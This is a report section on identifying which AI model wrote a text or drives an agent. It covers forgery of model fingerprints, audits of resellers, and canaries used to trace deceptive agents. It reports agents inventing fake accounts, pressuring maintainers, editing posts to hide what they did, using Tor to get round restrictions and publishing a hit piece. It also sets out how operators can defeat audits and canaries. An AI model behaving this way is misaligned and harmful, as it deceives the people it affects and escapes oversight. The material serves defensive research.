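Adding an open-weight model to the list of possible sources helped the monitor a lot. The classifiers were probably recognising something that open-weight models have in common, for which the original list had no label. ForgePrint is built on a Gemma model, so its rewrites may carry traces of Gemma, but the classifiers assigned many of them to Qwen when Qwen was the extra option. They also assigned many rewrites by a Qwen version of ForgePrint to Gemma.

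The advantage didn't last once the forger adapted. Before further training, the Qwen version's target success was 19.0% with Gemma on the list and 29.0% with Qwen on it. After training on disguised versions of Gemma's own summaries, the rates rose to 69.3% and 71.3%. A monitor should still include open-weight models among the candidates, but a forger can train to get around this.

### How much the forgery result proves

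None of the classifiers had been trained on forged text. The forger succeeded less often when Gemma was added to the list, which suggests that its rewrites still differed from genuine text. A retrained classifier might well do better, as retrained classifiers did with disguised bloggers, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. They plan to share the trained forger and its rewrites only with named researchers working on defences. Those researchers could run the test, but most monitors couldn't use the rewrites to retrain their own classifiers.

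Summarising also leaves a model few choices about content. A model writing a news article from scratch chooses its own points and may invent sources, as Gemini does. A rewriter that keeps the content would keep these clues to which model wrote it, so such an article could be harder to forge. The four commercial models were also small and cheap, and the monitors were trained classifiers, not frontier models like those Desai and colleagues tested.

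The rewrites weren't very faithful, either. GPT-5.6 judged 720 of the rewritten news summaries against the original stories and accepted only 37%, though no person checked its decisions. One rewrite made a Grok summary about two young footballers look like Gemini's to three of the four classifiers, but left out the free kick that had made one of the players known. These errors don't explain the forger's success, since its target success was about the same among the accepted rewrites (70.6%) as overall (69.3%).

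Even with these limits, the result makes a match much weaker evidence when someone has a motive to forge it. On unmodified text, the classifiers give the right label 85.9% of the time and any particular wrong label 4.7% of the time on average. A verdict of "GPT" is therefore about 18 times as likely if GPT wrote the text as if another particular model did. If the only alternative is a forgery by ForgePrint, the verdict is only about 1.4 times as likely if GPT wrote the text (0.859 / 0.608). A match would then raise a 50% chance that GPT wrote the text to only 59%.

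Having many texts from the same source helps the monitor here too. The classifiers should label about 86 of 100 genuine GPT summaries as GPT's, and about 61 of 100 forged ones. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. The monitor would need genuine summaries of similar documents to know what share to expect. The forger could discard rewrites that its own classifier rejects, but it would also look suspicious if too many of the rest were labeled as GPT's.

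### Is the service supplying the model it sells?

Businesses and researchers often buy access to a model through another company. They see only the answers, so a dishonest seller can substitute a cheaper model. If customers check the answers with an attribution classifier, the seller has a reason to make the cheaper model's text look like the promised model's.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that passing off a cheap model's text as an expensive one's would cost very little. A thousand news summaries by Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.38 to produce, and disguising them on a rented consumer graphics card adds about $0.01. At list prices, the same summaries would cost between $2.34 from Grok 4.6 and $8.78 from Claude Opus 5. When a further-trained ForgePrint disguised Gemma's summaries as the four commercial models', classifiers that had Gemma as a possible answer named the intended model 68.3% of the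 time. However, the list prices are for large models and the forgeries imitated small ones, so the disguise might not work for a seller claiming to offer Opus.

Sellers may not need to disguise a substitute model, because few customers check which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. At two of the resellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, than like GPT-5.

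In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But some of the 11 mismatches make little sense as fraud. One reseller's GPT-5 mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5, and two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer 2.5 Flash. The method may sometimes confuse closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports but doesn't prove a model's identity, and that a mismatch doesn't prove intent to deceive.

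Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either. The method recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Different settings might explain the gap, but customers get less accurate answers whatever the cause.

A provider can also replace a cheaper model with a more expensive one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did the same with some customers who used outside coding tools. Anthropic competes with both companies, but it could see the requests arriving.

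A classifier that attributed one of those answers to Claude would have been right, even though the customer had good reason to believe that Kimi wrote it. Anthropic's logs don't contain text that Kimi K3 wrote itself, but they may contain text that customers received under Kimi's name. Even then, the logs would identify one of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that relayed the requests, not the customer.

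### Comparing a service with the real model

A customer can avoid relying on a single text by comparing many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The customer sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions where two answers to a prompt have the same token. The difference between the two sources is then:

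difference = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose a prompt has one-word answers. The trusted copy outputs "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the service outputs each half the time. Two answers match with probability 0.68 if both come from the trusted copy, and with probability 0.5 if both come from the service or one comes from each. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service behaved exactly like the trusted copy, the difference would be zero.

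Two sets of answers always differ a little, even when they come from the same model. To allow for this, the customer can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and see how often random splits produce a difference as large as the original one.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected watermarked or quantised versions of a model 77.4% of the time. (Quantised models store their weights less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run.) When a different model had replaced the original, a version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens always detected the change, except for swaps between some Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

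Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the model that Meta had released. Compression, a watermark or a wrongly applied setting can also change the answers, so these results don't prove that all 11 had substituted another model. All the services run by Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is one of the company's founders.

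### How a seller could pass the audit

Compressed copies of a model are very hard to tell from the original by style. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Similar classifiers easily tell different models apart. A compressed copy keeps the original's stylistic fingerprint, so it can pass as the full model without any forgery.

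The statistical test also has trouble with compressed models. Cai and colleagues found that it detected compressed versions of smaller Llama models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but not when the seller mixed in answers from the uncompressed model. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest one.

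ForgePrint would probably be less effective against this statistical test than against a classifier. A text can fool a classifier by looking more like the target model's than like any other listed model's, but disguised answers pass the statistical test only if they vary in the same way as the real model's. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this, and a seller who disguised only some of the answers might still pass.

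A newer audit leaves a rewriter almost nothing to work with. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Models have favourites, so the auditor asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 earlier answers to each question from the real model. The comparison uses a standard statistic:

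χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose the real model picked the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, and the service picked it in 20 of 50. If both had the same preferences, we would expect the service to have picked 7 about 34 times, based on their combined answers. Adding up the terms for both sources gives a χ² of about 20, which would arise by chance about once in 120,000 comparisons. The audit then combines the results from all five questions.

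Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 recent models. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Its threshold allows a false alarm in about 5% of audits of honest services, so a customer who checked an honest service every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

An honest seller can also fail the audit after changing the model's settings, such as its standing instructions. A dishonest seller could pass by recognising the audit's questions and sending only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues describe the same weakness in audits that use well-known test questions. Customers could make the questions harder to recognise by changing them and mixing them with ordinary requests.

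When a service reports the probability of each token, an audit can use those probabilities as well as the text. They are more sensitive than the wording to changes in the model, but many services don't report them, and the customer needs a trusted copy of the model to compare them with. The same model's probabilities also vary slightly between computers and software.

Cai and colleagues think the most reliable solution is special hardware that certifies which model is running. In their test with a small Llama model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when the computer was handling 64 requests at once, but users waited about 16% longer for the first word. The customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the seller has to agree to use the hardware, which a dishonest seller has good reason to refuse.

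## Do an agent's actions and answers identify it when its prose does not?

A monitor watching an AI agent work can use more than the agent's prose to identify it. The monitor can also see the agent click, scroll, fill in forms and retry failed commands, and it may be able to ask the agent questions. Rewriting the agent's messages doesn't change these actions or prevent the monitor from asking questions.

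### How an agent moves around a website

Websites can often identify the model driving a browsing agent, as Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues found in *Known By Their Actions* (2026). They ran 14 models through the same *harness*, the software that shows a model the browser and turns its decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The agents looked up answers on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script in the page recorded the time of every click, scroll and keypress. The researchers calculated 41 features from each visit, such as the average pause between clicks, and trained a classifier to identify the model from those features without using any of its text.

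The classifier's score is *F1*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of visits labelled with a model's name that came from that model. *Recall* is the share of a model's visits that the classifier labelled correctly, or 1 minus the false-negative rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Claude makes 75 visits and the classifier labels 80 visits "Claude", 60 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.77.

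The paper's headline F1 of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%. Guessing would give about 7%, so a model's actions clearly help identify it, but the classifier still made many mistakes.

It also needed a fairly long visit. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the score for complete visits.

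The classifier did much worse when a visit could come from a model it hadn't trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag its visits as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.84 for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks, but 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite on another. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when it was included in the training, yet one of the easiest to mistake for another model when it was left out.

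### When the agent changes its routine

The classifier relied mostly on timing, such as how long an agent waited before acting and how much its pauses varied, so adding random delays between actions greatly reduced its accuracy. After retraining on visits with these delays, it recovered most of that accuracy by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they pressed.

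Lugoloobi and colleagues also told four open-weight models to follow a fixed procedure when shopping. The table shows the average F1, where guessing would give about 0.25.

| Classifier trained on | Ordinary instructions | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | not tested | 0.955 |
| Both | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The procedure changed how the models shopped, but they still shopped differently from one another. A classifier trained on the new routine told them apart at least as well as before. Similarly, retrained classifiers identified bloggers from posts that Mutant-X had altered.

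A new harness is a bigger obstacle. A classifier trained to distinguish six models on one harness scored 0.10 to 0.21 on another, where guessing would give about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to 0.74 to 0.81. The fingerprint also depends on the website. A classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored only 0.30 on Amazon.

A monitor therefore needs samples of each model using the same harness on the same site. Retraining the classifier takes about three seconds, but collecting the original visits took about three days and $2,890 in fees. If an operator has written a private harness, the monitor may be unable to collect samples.

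### Is it the model or the software?

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report perfect accuracy in distinguishing six web agents from each other, from people and from traditional web crawlers. They built a website with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over it, and sent each agent through it 30 times. They recorded mouse and keyboard activity, as well as how each agent's computer connected to the site.

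Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so whatever reliably separates them must come mainly from their software or the machines they ran on. For example, 89% of Browser Use's requests had a combination of headers (the technical details sent with each request for a page) that no real browser would send. Skyvern pressed almost no keys, because it fills in forms directly instead of typing.

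Some of the signals may not even identify the software. The agents' encryption preferences split them into two groups, but Kang and colleagues think the split reflects the host machine's processor. If so, moving an agent to another server could put it in the other group.

The remaining three agents came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their connections looked very similar, and they differed mainly in how they used the mouse and keyboard. Each had its own model and its own software, so the experiment can't show which caused the differences. The 100% accuracy is evidence that a website can recognise an agent product, but not that it can recognise a model.

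Recognising the product could still help to identify the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' method requires a classifier trained on the harness in use, and a monitor that has identified the harness can choose the right classifier.

### Mistakes and repairs

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, try to identify the model from its errors. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so one family may miscopy a string of unusual characters that another copies easily. The auditor asks the agent to pass such a string, unchanged, to a tool that accepts only correctly formatted input. If the model garbles the string, the tool returns an error message and the model tries again.

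The kind of error points to the model's family, and the sequence of attempted repairs points to a particular model within it. After one error, for example, Llama 3 8B often cut the string short and got stuck in a loop of failures, while the larger Llama 3 70B more often fixed the formatting. AgentTrace estimates how likely each candidate was to produce the whole sequence:

P(sequence | model) = P(first result | model) × P(first repair | first result, model) × P(second repair | first repair, first result, model) × …

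Suppose two models both make a certain error 60% of the time, but one then fixes the formatting in 70% of cases and the other in 20%. The error followed by that fix has a probability of 0.42 under the first model and 0.12 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. AgentTrace adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over many sequences, after adjusting for the length of each one so that long loops don't dominate the total.

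The researchers tested GPT-4o and five open-weight models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. With 50 strings per test, AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% for a stylometric classifier and about 17% for guessing. With ten strings, AgentTrace's accuracy was 92.8%.

Accuracy was 66.8% with only the first result of each test, almost exactly what a method would score if it always identified the model's family and then guessed between the two Llama models or the two Qwen models. Nearly all the information that distinguished models within a family therefore came from the repairs.

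Telling the models to deny their identity barely affected AgentTrace, whose accuracy stayed above 94% under three sets of standing instructions. But all six models date from 2024, and newer ones may garble too few strings for the method to work as well. The software between the model and its tools also stayed the same in every test. An operator controls that software, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some versions would suppress part of the signal.

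The auditor must also be able to give the agent tasks and see its tool calls. A company whose server is under attack sees only the effects of the attacker's commands. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls identification from this evidence "blind fingerprinting" and describes decoy services whose requirements reveal differences between attacking models.

### Asking the agent questions

Asking an agent which model it runs on is nearly useless, because an operator can tell it to lie. An auditor can instead use probe questions, chosen so that different models give different answers and copies of the same model give similar ones. The auditor records each candidate model's answers, puts the same questions to the unknown system, and looks for the closest match. LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues published in 2025, asks eight such questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that its accuracy was over 95%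 across 42 model versions.

Fixed questions, such as LLMmap's, are less reliable for identifying the model behind a service that adds detailed instructions of its own. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) combined 12 models with 18 sets of instructions, for roles such as medical assistant and event planner. LLMmap picked the right model from a list of 27 in 36.6% of the 216 combinations. In a separate check, a filter that blocks off-topic requests would have rejected 133 of 144 attempts to ask LLMmap's questions.

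AdaptPrint writes questions to suit the service and then builds on its answers:

1. It asks the service a question about its own subject, specific enough that a model should answer in much the same way each time.
2. It asks every candidate the same question, and also has each one continue the service's answer from partway through.
3. It asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question.
4. It names the candidate whose answers and continuations are most similar to the service's text.

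AdaptPrint identified the right model in 80.6% of cases using three starting questions (six requests to the service). The filter rejected only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 starting questions.

Much of AdaptPrint's lead disappeared when the older methods had better reference samples. ZeroPrint, another method with fixed questions, scored 48.1% when its reference answers all came from one general set of instructions. It scored 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint, when the reference answers came from many sets of instructions and the list of candidates was shortened to 12.

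A monitor could easily fit six ordinary questions into a conversation with a suspected agent. However, the services in this experiment were assistants that answered at length, and nobody had told them to hide their model. An agent posing as a person might send replies of a few words, which would leave much less text to compare. AdaptPrint also assumes that the same model answers every question, but some services send different requests to different models.

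### When the host resists

A developer that releases a model's weights may later want to recognise the model when someone else runs it as a service. One approach is an inserted fingerprint, a secret question and answer that the developer trains into the model. Another is to leave the model unchanged and search for strange inputs to which it already gives a distinctive answer.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten such schemes against a host that wants to avoid recognition. The host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions. It must also keep the service useful for customers. The measure is the share of secret questions that fail to reveal the model:

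- For eight of the ten schemes, all the questions failed.
- For EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts about novels, 94% failed.
- For a scheme that trains a watermark into answers on one subject, such as health, 65% failed.

The host usually lost less than a tenth of the model's accuracy on standard tests, and often almost none.

Some of the 100% failure rates drop when the developer checks answers less strictly, but most questions still fail. When the developer accepted the secret word anywhere in the reply, 95% of the questions failed for one of those eight schemes and about 90% for another. Asking EditMF's questions in several wordings cut its failure rate to about 70% on a small Llama model, but the rate stayed near 95% on a Qwen model.

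The test also excluded any host that could run a second model of the same quality, since such a host would have no reason to steal the first. An operator hiding an agent may well have several good models, which would give it more options than the host in this study. Nasery and colleagues recommend that future schemes use questions that look like real users' questions and stop relying on exact memorised answers.

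### How much the host knows

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), shows how much depends on keeping the details secret. Their method, LLMPrint, works on models whose weights the developer has already released. It searches for 300 prompts that leave the model almost undecided between two words, such as "cat" and "dog", but with a slight preference for one. A model derived from the original should keep many of these preferences, while an unrelated model should share few of them:

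agreement = prompts on which both models prefer the same word / 300

threshold = average agreement of unrelated models + 1.64 × their standard deviation

LLMPrint classifies a suspected model as derived from the original if its agreement with the original reaches the threshold. On average, derived models agreed with the original on about 60% of prompts and unrelated models on about 14%.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 693 modified versions of five small open-weight models. Using only the text of the answers, it recognised between 81% and 98% of the versions derived from each model and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the others. It did slightly better overall when the service also reported the probability of each token.

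The researchers then acted as a hostile host and retrained versions of Llama 3 8B that LLMPrint had recognised.

| What the host knows | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| The prompts and the word pairs | 0% |
| The method and its settings, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

Only the last row fits Hu and colleagues' description of this as strong robustness. They consider the middle row stricter than a realistic attack, but their paper gives the settings and the code is public, so a developer who used LLMPrint as published would get a result closer to 16.7% than to 96.7%. Choosing different settings and keeping them private would probably help a lot.

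The text-only test also requires 100 answers to each of the 300 prompts, or 30,000 requests, which a suspicious host could easily notice. Finding the prompts needs the original model's weights, so outsiders can't use LLMPrint to recognise Claude or GPT.

Besides hiding which model it runs, a dishonest host can make that model pass for another. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Probe questions can therefore produce a forged match, just as a rewritten text can.

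### What each signal costs to change

| Signal | What the monitor needs | What an operator would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Request headers and encryption preferences | The website's server records | The agent's software or its machine |
| Timing of actions | A script on the page, and samples from the same harness and site | The agent's speed |
| Choice of actions | The same, with about 100 recorded events | The harness, since new instructions work only until the monitor retrains |
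| Errors and repairs | Permission to set tasks, and a view of the tool calls | The software between the model and its tools, or the model |
| Answers to ordinary probe questions | A way to ask questions, and access to the candidate models | The model, or the service's willingness to answer |
| Inserted fingerprints | The secret questions, and training before the model's release | How the host runs the model |

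Headers are the easiest signal to change, because changing them doesn't affect how well the agent works. The only drawback of a slower pace is the extra time, which matters to an agent handling thousands of accounts but hardly at all to one patiently deceiving a single person. Inserted fingerprints are also easy to defeat, at least for a host that has the model's weights.

A model's choice of actions and the way it repairs its errors are probably the hardest traits to change, since they come from how the model does its work. An operator who replaces the model to get rid of them may end up with a less capable agent. The evidence is still narrow, though, coming from two websites for the choice of actions and six old models for error repair.

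An agent that tries to hide its own identity has fewer options than an operator who tries to hide it. The agent can wait, follow a different routine or decline to answer a question, but it usually can't replace its harness, and it can't choose how its model divides text into tokens. Errors and repairs may therefore identify an agent more reliably when the agent is the one hiding, but none of these studies tested an agent that was trying to suppress them.

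## How can a deceptive agent be traced after the fact?

In the best-documented cases of 2026, either the organisation running the hostile agent found it in its own records or the operator came forward. Nobody identified an agent from the way it wrote. Attribution is difficult mainly because the people who see the harm rarely have access to the records that identify the account.

### Fake accounts in a government test

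In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

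AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempted supply-chain attack, an attack that corrupts software other people's programs depend on. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public project on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake accounts for several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it told a maintainer who had warned it, "I don't think your warning is fair". After a public challenge, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

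Outsiders stopped the attack by judging the code, which they could do without knowing whether its author was a person, a model or a government institute. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

On 28 July, a network alert led AISI's security staff to the agent, which was sending data from a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Tor hides the source from whoever receives the traffic, but AISI could see which machine was sending it. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

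The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had the records all along, but no system was monitoring the runs as they happened.

Tracing the agents by their GitHub accounts alone would have been confusing. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who pooled all the text from one account could therefore have combined the work of several agents.

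AISI's records showed what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

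Logs of a model's reasoning can be incomplete too. The news site The Record reports that a smaller model Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning appeared at one point to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering, though the summary later resumed. A log of an agent's actions is probably more useful for tracing it than the agent's explanation of them.

### The operator who came forward

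Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project required the involvement of a human who understood the code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the attack the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

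Shambaugh already knew that the author was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, but he didn't know who had set it up. He pointed out that no company could shut such agents down, because they use both commercial and open models and run on hundreds of thousands of personal machines.

Using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh found from the agent's public activity that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published its attack eight hours into that period. As he argues in a later post on The Shamblog, this is good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time, but it doesn't show who owned the agent. He also tried plotting the agent's activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

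Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable" and asked its owner to contact him. To prove ownership, the person would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. About six days after the attack, the operator came forward in a post on the agent's blog. Access to the blog was evidence that this person controlled the agent, but the post didn't give the operator's name.

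Shambaugh could use style as evidence once he had texts by both the agent and its operator. In his last post on The Shamblog, he notes that the agent's writing was full of dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions, while the operator's statement had spelling errors and wandered more. The statement also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor.

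From these clues and the timing, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and the style clues do little to distinguish the first two possibilities, because the agent would have written the text in either case.

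The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. Even correctly identifying the model that wrote one post would have led Shambaugh to only one of those companies, whose logs covered only part of the agent's work.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators traced the intrusion to its source only when Hugging Face's inquiry converged with a separate OpenAI inquiry into unusual activity in an evaluation.

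### Inventing a person is not disguising a style

Mythos 5 invented people without anyone telling it to deceive. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports similar behaviour in OpenAI's model, which was told only to complete a hacking exercise but created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were simulated, so no real developer received the comments.

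An agent can give three accounts different names and backgrounds but write every message in its usual style, and a stylometric comparison might then link them. These tests provide evidence of invented identities and, in Mythos 5's case, edited posts, but they don't establish that any model has disguised its style unprompted.

To show that, researchers would need to compare a persona's messages with the same model's ordinary messages on the same subject and to the same kind of reader. They would also need to distinguish changes in style meant to hide the model from changes that only fit the character. A model that invents a tired, irritable developer might write shorter sentences because the character would, without trying to avoid recognition.

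The case of the agent MJ Rathbun shows how hard it can be to tell who chose a style. Its standing instructions were to be brief, to swear when it suited the moment, and never to open with "Great question". The agent could edit these instructions, and Shambaugh couldn't establish which lines it had written. Even if the agent chose the style, it probably wasn't trying to hide, because it openly presented itself as an AI. Even with these instructions, its posts had what Shambaugh called "extremely strong" signs of AI writing.

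### What a provider can find in its logs

A provider can search a very large number of records if it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but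 no others as serious.

The number of transcripts was therefore manageable, but the first search failed because it didn't cover the right ones. Anthropic also had advantages that wouldn't apply to an investigation of a stranger's complaint. It was looking for misbehaviour by its own models, largely in its own tests, and it knew what kind of evidence to look for.

Someone deceived by an unknown agent doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider wouldn't know which of its many sessions to examine. It could search its stored outputs for text with a similar meaning, but this may fail if the operator rewrote the agent's messages before sending them. Chocron and colleagues propose marking the agent's input text instead.

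### Marking what the agent reads

A *canary* is distinctive content that investigators place where an agent will read it, so that the model's provider can later find it in its logs. Because a canary is in the model's input, rather than in its output like a fingerprint or watermark, it is logged under the account that paid for the agent's replies, however well the operator disguises them.

The procedure of Chocron and colleagues has four steps:

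1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts one or more canaries into something the agent will read. This could be a reply to its message or a page it is likely to visit.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the content, and sends each provider the canaries and a short period to search.
3. Each provider searches the inputs of the sessions that were active in that period.
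4. The provider ranks the sessions that match. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or give the result to the investigator for further inquiry or legal action.

The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters. Suppose a fraud team includes the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to a scammer's agent at 14:03. The team then asks providers which sessions received that code between 14:00 and 14:06, and a match leads to a particular account.

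In the experiments, the search recovered every code placed in a conversation or in a server's response when nobody filtered the agent's input. Ordinary processing can also lose a code before it reaches the model. A phone agent's speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, or a browsing agent may summarise the page and leave it out.

The best place for a code is therefore in content the agent needs. In one test, Chocron and colleagues put a filter between a hacking agent and the websites it attacked. The filter had no information about the canaries, but it removed strings that looked like tracking codes. Codes in filenames got through 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in the hidden tags that describe a web page.

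An investigator can use any sufficiently long passage that the agent read in place of a prepared code, if no other session in the period contains it. A victim who kept the messages they sent the agent may therefore already have a usable canary. This matters when the agent has stopped responding and nobody can get it to read anything new.

The procedure might have worked in both GitHub cases. Mythos 5 and MJ Rathbun both read and answered maintainers' comments, so a code in a comment would have entered a provider's logs, unless Rathbun was using a model on its operator's own computer at the time. Switching providers wouldn't have prevented a match, because the investigator needs only the session in which a model read the code. But the investigator would have had to ask every provider.

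### Canaries made of meaning

An operator who knows about canaries can have another program rewrite everything before the agent's main model reads it, which easily destroys a reference code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use *semantic canaries*, which are properties that a paraphrase is supposed to preserve, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page.

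Any one of these properties is common. Plenty of callers are angry, so the investigator secretly picks a combination from a long list and asks the provider for sessions that contain most of it. Suppose the list has 30 properties, the investigator picks five, and the provider reports any session with at least three of them. To escape, the operator has to remove enough of the five to leave only two:

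removals needed = properties picked − match threshold + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3

The operator may know all 30 properties on the list but not which five the investigator picked. If the operator could cleanly remove ten of the 30 from everything the agent reads, the investigator would still find a match 81% of the time. Removing 15 would prevent a match half the time, and the operator would have to remove 28 to prevent one every time.

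Each removal also weakens the agent, because the investigator chooses properties that the agent needs. A scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is frightened or suspicious will choose worse replies. The operator could instead abandon every conversation that contains at least three of the 30 properties, but many innocent conversations contain three of them by chance.

### How well they survive an opponent

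Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent solving hacking challenges. In the table, the investigator always picked five properties. "Rephrased" means the operator reworded all the input without knowing the list. "Targeted" means the operator knew the list and rewrote every listed property it found.

| Setting | Needed for a match | Caught, unaltered | Caught, rephrased | Caught, targeted | False-positive rate |
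|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing had little effect on the canaries, but targeted rewriting defeated most of those in conversations, the setting closest to an agent deceiving a person. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so a rewriter is likely to miss some of the signs, whereas a short chat message may show a property only once.

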